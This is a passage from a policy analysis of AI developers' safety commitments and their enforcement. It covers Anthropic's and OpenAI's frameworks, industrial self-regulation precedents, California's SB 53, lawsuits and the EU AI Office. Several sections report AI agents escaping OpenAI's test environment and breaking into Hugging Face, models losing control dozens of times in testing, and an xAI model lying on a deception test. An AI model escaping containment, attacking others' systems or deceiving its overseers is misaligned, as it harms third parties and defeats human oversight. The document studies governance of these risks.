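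Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, teams that had to run a full assessment every three months had no time to improve their tests. But outsiders had little way to tell whether a change fixed a flaw in the policy or gave in to pressure. The timing of the decision about insiders looks bad, even if Anthropic is right that few employees could steal a model and that theft was a small part of the danger.

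The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0.

One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models had arrived before it ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to persuade anyone else. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. And one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone, since the research organisation RAND judged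 in a report that stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on the argument of a developer in an assurance game. Anthropic says that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone could find out whether it would have kept it.

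Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply once the company has, or is about to have, a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Anthropic's position at that point | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead, with no rival about to catch up | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
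| All rivals at the frontier have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| Level with or behind a rival whose safeguards are weak | No promise to delay |

The bottom row seems the most likely to apply. The middle row requires strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from that commitment. If five rivals each had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all five did would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even then, Anthropic would need proof, which its rivals may not want to provide. The promise in the top row is more useful, but it can last no longer than Anthropic's lead, so a three-month lead would mean a delay of about three months at most.

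Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Some people say Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy bound the company. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed for revision, and the company openly announced and explained the change. In the terms used earlier, it withdrew a promise rather than cheating on one. But anyone who had relied on the promise, for instance by taking a job there or arguing that regulation could wait, lost just as much as if Anthropic had cheated.

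The rules for changing the policy make another withdrawal fairly easy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or observe a waiting period.

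Other parts of the policy have become stronger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it wants to proceed mainly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must agree. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic also sets public goals and assesses its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, which the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. These measures don't oblige the company to stop, but they would help someone else judge whether it should.

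On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but the company had not promised it beforehand, so a rival deciding in October whether to hold back could not have counted on it. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's recent steps over time. Anthropic still lists the July version of its policy as current, so the 14-day wait it announced in November is even easier for the company to abandon than the policy itself.

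### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI still has a written commitment to stop development, and that commitment was tested in August 2026. Its 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

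On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold and made a significant number of other jobs wait until they met new security rules. Smaller training runs continued.

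The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, only 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. "Halt further development" sounds like a complete stop, and OpenAI stopped only part of the work. OpenAI could reply that it had only preliminary evidence in early August and had put stronger safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating. It is also hard to know how much the threshold contributed to the two-week pause, because the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. A company without a framework might also have paused after such an embarrassment.

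The bigger weakness was that the framework required Critical safeguards for Critical models but left OpenAI to decide later what those safeguards were. OpenAI therefore set the standard when it already knew what the model could do and had an expensive training run waiting. It may have chosen well. OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay, and in its tests Astra respected security restrictions far more reliably than the previous model. But if it had chosen badly, nobody outside the company could have pointed to a sentence in the framework that it had broken.

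Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated back to 2023, when such models were hypothetical. OpenAI says it will revise the framework. It has also brought in four outside organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The next time a model reaches a threshold, outsiders should know more about what happens inside OpenAI, but they still could not order the company to stop.

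### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The invented plan has a clause requiring a developer to spend a fifth of its research computing on safety. OpenAI made a similar promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said the team had at times struggled to get computing power for its research. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. Some of these sources may have had grievances, and OpenAI has never published figures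 that would settle the question.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and OpenAI was growing fast. If its total computing power tripled every year, that amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. It was also unclear whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team very little in the first year.

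Outsiders could not see OpenAI's usage records, could not be sure what the 20% was a percentage of, and had no date on which to declare a breach. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but that computing power is used to run a safeguard and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. A usable version of the clause would specify the total, define what counts as safety research, and require an auditor to publish the result every quarter. The departures of Sutskever and Leike embarrassed OpenAI, so the promise had some consequences, but they came too late to get the team its computing power.

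### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. Members reported on their own progress, at first without outside inspection, and the programme had no explicit penalty for a member that did nothing.

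In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tracked roughly 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American law requires factories to report. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than was typical in their line of business were also more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. One explanation is that membership protected weak companies from criticism while requiring little of them. The association introduced independent certification in the 2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied.

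American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that the operators cooperated because they believed another accident anywhere might end the whole industry. INPO sent teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant every year or two. Chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and an industry-owned insurer took INPO's judgements into account. Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990.

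| | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The members themselves | Inspection teams from the institute |
| What a poor performer faced | Nothing explicit | Disgrace among peers, higher insurance costs, a possible referral to the regulator |
| Regulator in the background | Environmental agencies, which did not enforce the codes | One that could close a plant |
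| What happened | Members improved more slowly than non-members | Shutdowns fell by about three-quarters |

INPO deserves only part of the credit for the last figure, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules during the same years. INPO also needed the commission's help, having complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

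As with the nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI company would probably bring harsh regulation on all of them. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 did affect a rival, Anthropic, which Axios reports afterwards found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. But the utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers, and regulators usually let them pass on the cost in electricity bills. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who could see a company's most valuable secrets, and some rivals would suspect that the secrets were leaking.

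Short and Toffel (2010) looked more directly at the role of the law in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had told the environmental regulator that they would police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

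These findings are evidence against relying on promises instead of regulation. Self-regulation worked best where regulators were already active and worst at the companies that most needed to improve. The findings also count against using threats to get promises from companies, though the threats in the study were aimed at particular sites, and a general expectation that Congress might act one day puts much less pressure on companies. Air-quality inspectors also know what to measure. Monitoring an AI developer closely would be harder, and the study can't show that it would have the same effect.

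The latest American promises will be a partial test. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord calls for the companies to be inspected, and the White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without inspections or a law, the accord would resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO.

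### Promises as a trial run for law

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make and revise them at a pace a legislature would struggle to match. Companies signed the first White House commitments eight months after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, including five times in 2026. Some revisions weakened the policy, but others fixed rules that did not work, such as a threshold for automated research that Anthropic says has "proven difficult to operationalize".

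Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the White House commitments, accept that a company that doesn't face legal penalties can aim at something other than minimising its legal risk, and can apply one approach in several countries. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Even imperfect commitments may do more good than stronger legislation that fails to pass, if several companies adopt them.

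Sceptics worry that promises delay legislation by making it look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. This danger is real, and it is greatest when nobody checks what companies have done. Legislators learned much less from the 2023 commitments than they could have, because the companies did not have to report their actions. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish an account of their actions after, say, six months, so that even failed commitments provide some evidence.

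Voluntary safety frameworks seem to have helped advance legislation. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have all begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to address its legal duties in California and the EU, based on its voluntary framework. A company in that position can still change its voluntary commitments, but it now has to consider how a regulator will view the changes.

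## Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans

A legislature can require a company to publish and follow a safety plan that the company writes itself, and can make a breach an offence. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. The first American laws on frontier AI use much of his design, but California's law leaves out his main safeguard against empty plans.

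### Why let a company write its own rules

In Braithwaite's scheme, each company would write rules to suit its own circumstances. A regulator would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lenient. A compliance team inside the company would check whether managers obeyed, and the head of the team would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled it. American coal mines already followed a version of this. Operators wrote plans for supporting the roofs of their own mines, federal officials approved them, and inspectors could penalise an operator that departed from its plan.

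The arrangement is most useful where the company knows much more than the regulator. Rock varies from mine to mine, so a single national rule on roof supports would be wasteful in some mines and dangerous in others. Frontier AI has a similar problem, and the models also change every few months. A 2023 law that named particular tests might by now require developers to run tests that are no longer very informative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains California's approach in these terms. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

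Under these laws, a company can still write a plan too vague to break. Two dates are enough to prove a breach of the invented plan's testing clause. If the company instead promised to "assess models at appropriate points in development", it could skip the test and nobody could prove a breach.

Braithwaite expected some companies to try this, which is why the regulator's approval mattered. But a regulator that knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to judge them. It could at least compare companies' plans and insist on the best existing practice. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, that would produce a much better framework than any company had published by 2025.

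### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis calls it "light-touch" and narrower than the vetoed bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry lobbied to weaken it further.

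SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the main ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

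The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to say about each topic, and no official has to approve the framework. The company can also change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could relax a rule, release a model the next day and announce the change four weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

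When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of these assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

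Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A company can be fined for failing to publish or report, making a materially false statement about its safety practices, or failing to follow its own framework. The act does not give the state power to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

### Whistleblowers

California has no inspectors inside AI companies, so it depends heavily on employees to reveal breaches. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If a dismissed employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting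 channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports with directors every quarter.

These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that a colleague had skipped a safety test might well not be protected. Late amendments narrowed the group of protected staff, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

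"Illusion" is a little strong, because an older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and under SB 53 a company breaks the law when it breaks its own framework. But the protection depends on what the framework promises. If it promises nothing definite about testing, an engineer who sees a skipped test may have no violation to report.

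### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator to assess large developers and report on them each year. These duties begin in January 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the office works.

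Illinois has enacted a law that, like California's SB 53, requires safety frameworks, public disclosure and incident reporting. Ziosi counts both the Illinois law and New York's as inspired by SB 53. Because the same few companies sell their models in all three states, they will probably adopt the strictest reporting deadline as their normal practice.

### Alleged breaches

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised xAI for missing its deadline, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released it without them.

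OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the same documents, did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

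OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it after building the model and benefited from the interpretation, though it may have been sincere about what it meant. When an insurance policy is unclear, courts often interpret it in the policyholder's favor because the insurer drafted it. A legislature could apply the same rule against companies that draft their own safety frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

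The second set of allegations concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework describes three tiers of risk for each of hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but it sets out no tiers for that and calls OpenAI's approach exploratory. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had since released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The company had published assessments of these models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

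OpenAI has a reasonable defence in the wording of its legal framework, which commits it to estimating risks with these tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework also describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, apart from those about AI improving itself. The Midas Project's best argument is that the statute requires OpenAI to summarise the assessments it made under the legal framework, so it should have summarised the results of any assessment of loss of control. If it made none, it would have to explain why an assessment was not practicable in the months when its agents were escaping from test environments.

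Companies other than OpenAI have faced similar complaints. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher alleges that Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think in February 2026 and cited safety tests of an older model. Google said the older tests applied, and later said it had run more. Gallagher also describes a case from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, when xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

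Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made the accusation, so this is one side's account. The xAI case still shows the value of putting a number in a safety promise. Anyone could check that 71.9 exceeded 50, so the company was left to argue about which models the promise covered.

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases, so the duty to follow a framework has not yet been shown to meet Ellickson's standard of routine punishment. But the law is less than a year old, and the state could be investigating in private.

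### The Hugging Face incident

The first hard case was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. The agents involved had escaped from OpenAI's test environment and were running on unreleased experimental models. OpenAI announced the incident itself.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report.

| What the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
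|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Nothing near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Control was lost, but with no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

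The last definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could also argue that its agents exploited a badly secured test environment without deceiving anyone. But escaping and attacking another company looks like evidence of greater catastrophic risk, and a test of one ability isn't necessarily designed to provoke an escape.

Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. But the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Whichever reading is right, the reporting duty is badly drafted if it leaves lawmakers unsure whether it applied to the year's best-known AI accident.

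A high reporting threshold might keep the Office of Emergency Services from missing serious reports among trivial ones. But California later alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a small team could read 80 reports. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required companies to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model had acted on its own without a user's request. That definition would have fitted the break-in much better, because it covers warning signs as well as disasters.

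SB 53's duty to publish risk assessments also did not cover the experimental models, because it applies only when a company makes a model available to others. The law still applied to them in part, since a company's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting round oversight. But OpenAI's framework says only that its assessments cover internally deployed models "in some cases", which makes a breach hard to identify.

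A month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the act to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. It might not cover an agent that disabled its developer's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls.

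### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. When he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that he opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company after the break-in. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

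No court has yet tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed their safeguards and ran them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint further accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

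Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded to his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If so, the state had trouble establishing basic facts even after a famous accident and with the legal power to demand documents.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

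The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53. Unfair competition law forbids business practices that are likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that anyone died or that damage reached $1 billion, because the offence is telling people one thing and doing another. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public.

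These laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes, neither of which SB 53 provides for. He could use these laws because SB 53 states that its duties add to existing law and do not limit remedies under it. If the legislature had made SB 53 the only remedy for AI accidents, as companies often request when they are regulated, California might have had no case.

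Using older law to enforce a safety plan has serious drawbacks. Courts disagree about how much nuisance law covers. California judges held three paint companies responsible for lead in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had applied nuisance law too broadly. The lead paint case also took 19 years from the first complaint to the final settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but would have to decide what counts as a safe test environment, probably after hearing experts who disagree.

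Florida had already used similar laws to sue over a different kind of harm, ChatGPT's effects on users. Its attorney general accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceptive practices, negligence and causing a public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before California's November case.

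### Federal subpoenas and a suit by nonprofits

Federal law also bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that ban. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios.

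The FTC has long enforced companies' promises, mostly about privacy. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches. This process might suit AI safety promises fairly well, since an order can spell out duties that the company's original statement left vague. But the main penalty can take years to arrive, as it did in Facebook's case.

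On 12 November 2026, four days before California's lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices.

The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that a group could qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Even if the nonprofits can sue, a judge may hesitate to stop an entire line of research unless a statute clearly authorises doing so.

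They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This is a sensible legal strategy because the warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But if a court treats such warnings as grounds for liability, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them.

### Why companies may promise less

Making companies liable for breaking their safety promises could lead them to write weaker safety plans, because liability penalizes broken promises but not weak ones.

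Suppose a precise promise to halt training would earn a company $20 million in goodwill from customers and recruits. The company sees a 10% chance that it will one day break the promise, which would cost it $300 million in penalties, legal fees and forced changes. The expected cost is $30 million, so making the promise would leave the company $10 million worse off. A vague promise might earn only $12 million in goodwill, but with a 1% chance of a provable breach, its expected cost would be $3 million, leaving the company $9 million better off. Doubling the penalties would widen the gap between the two promises.

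California has had a similar law for online privacy since 2004. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. The law made them disclose the kinds of information they collected but left them largely free to decide how much to collect. Many companies responded with long policies that reserved broad rights for themselves, which made the policies hard to violate.

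AI companies appear to be doing the same. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI published its separate legal framework three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" in some circumstances. In the equivalent passage of the legal one, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk, but it sets no figure for either term.

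The companies have a good reason for keeping a voluntary safety framework separate from their legal one. OpenAI says its voluntary framework goes beyond current legal requirements in places and is meant to advance the science of managing these risks. If every experimental commitment became a legal duty on publication, companies might stop publishing them. Keeping a separate, more modest legal document could let them continue to publish more ambitious commitments voluntarily.

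The California suit makes that protection less secure. Bonta's case rests on OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards, whether or not any law required the company to give them. If he wins, a company could also face a deception claim over a promise in a voluntary policy. That would make existing promises more binding, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less in their voluntary policies. They would still have some reason to be specific, because customers and recruits may distrust a developer that commits to nothing.

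Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a vague framework would itself break the law. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued against putting detailed standards in law, saying the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which are best. Gallagher largely accepts that politicians should not write the standards and suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes them under the oversight of a federal regulator.

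Independent checks would be less useful if the standards stayed weak, because an auditor can only confirm that a company followed the plan it wrote. California has begun with such checks; according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom signed a law in September to certify independent organisations that review AI models and recommend improvements.

Newsom's November proposals include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and wider incident reporting (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Bauer-Kahan has already introduced a bill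 that would lower the casualty threshold in SB 53 from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost reports that her bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the lower threshold alone would not have covered because nobody is known to have been hurt.

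## Government agencies that can inspect, fine and stop developers

California has no inspectors inside AI companies, and SB 53 does not give it the power to stop a training run. A specialised agency could have both. The European Union has had an agency with legal powers over the most capable AI models since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent yet, but its government has forced one company to withdraw two models and has asked other companies to hold back models.

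### From mandate to appeal

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its mandate comes from the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office could only ask companies to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

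An agency needs information before it can act. Companies must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which gives the EU AI Office something like the register that Hadfield recommends. The Office can then demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on each model, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Employees can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

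The Office also needs a standard to compare this information with. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control or help with chemical weapons, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code but Meta has not. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law, and the Commission has said it will ask them more questions. SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow whatever plan it wrote, while in Europe the Office can also decide that the plan is not good enough. This restores part of the safeguard that Braithwaite wanted.

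If the documents leave doubts, the Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The prospect of these powers changed the negotiations even before they took effect in August. Earlier in 2026, EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability worried them. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once August came, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

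*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company can also offer commitments during talks with the Commission, and the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments are much harder to abandon than a voluntary policy, which the company can cancel by publishing a new version.

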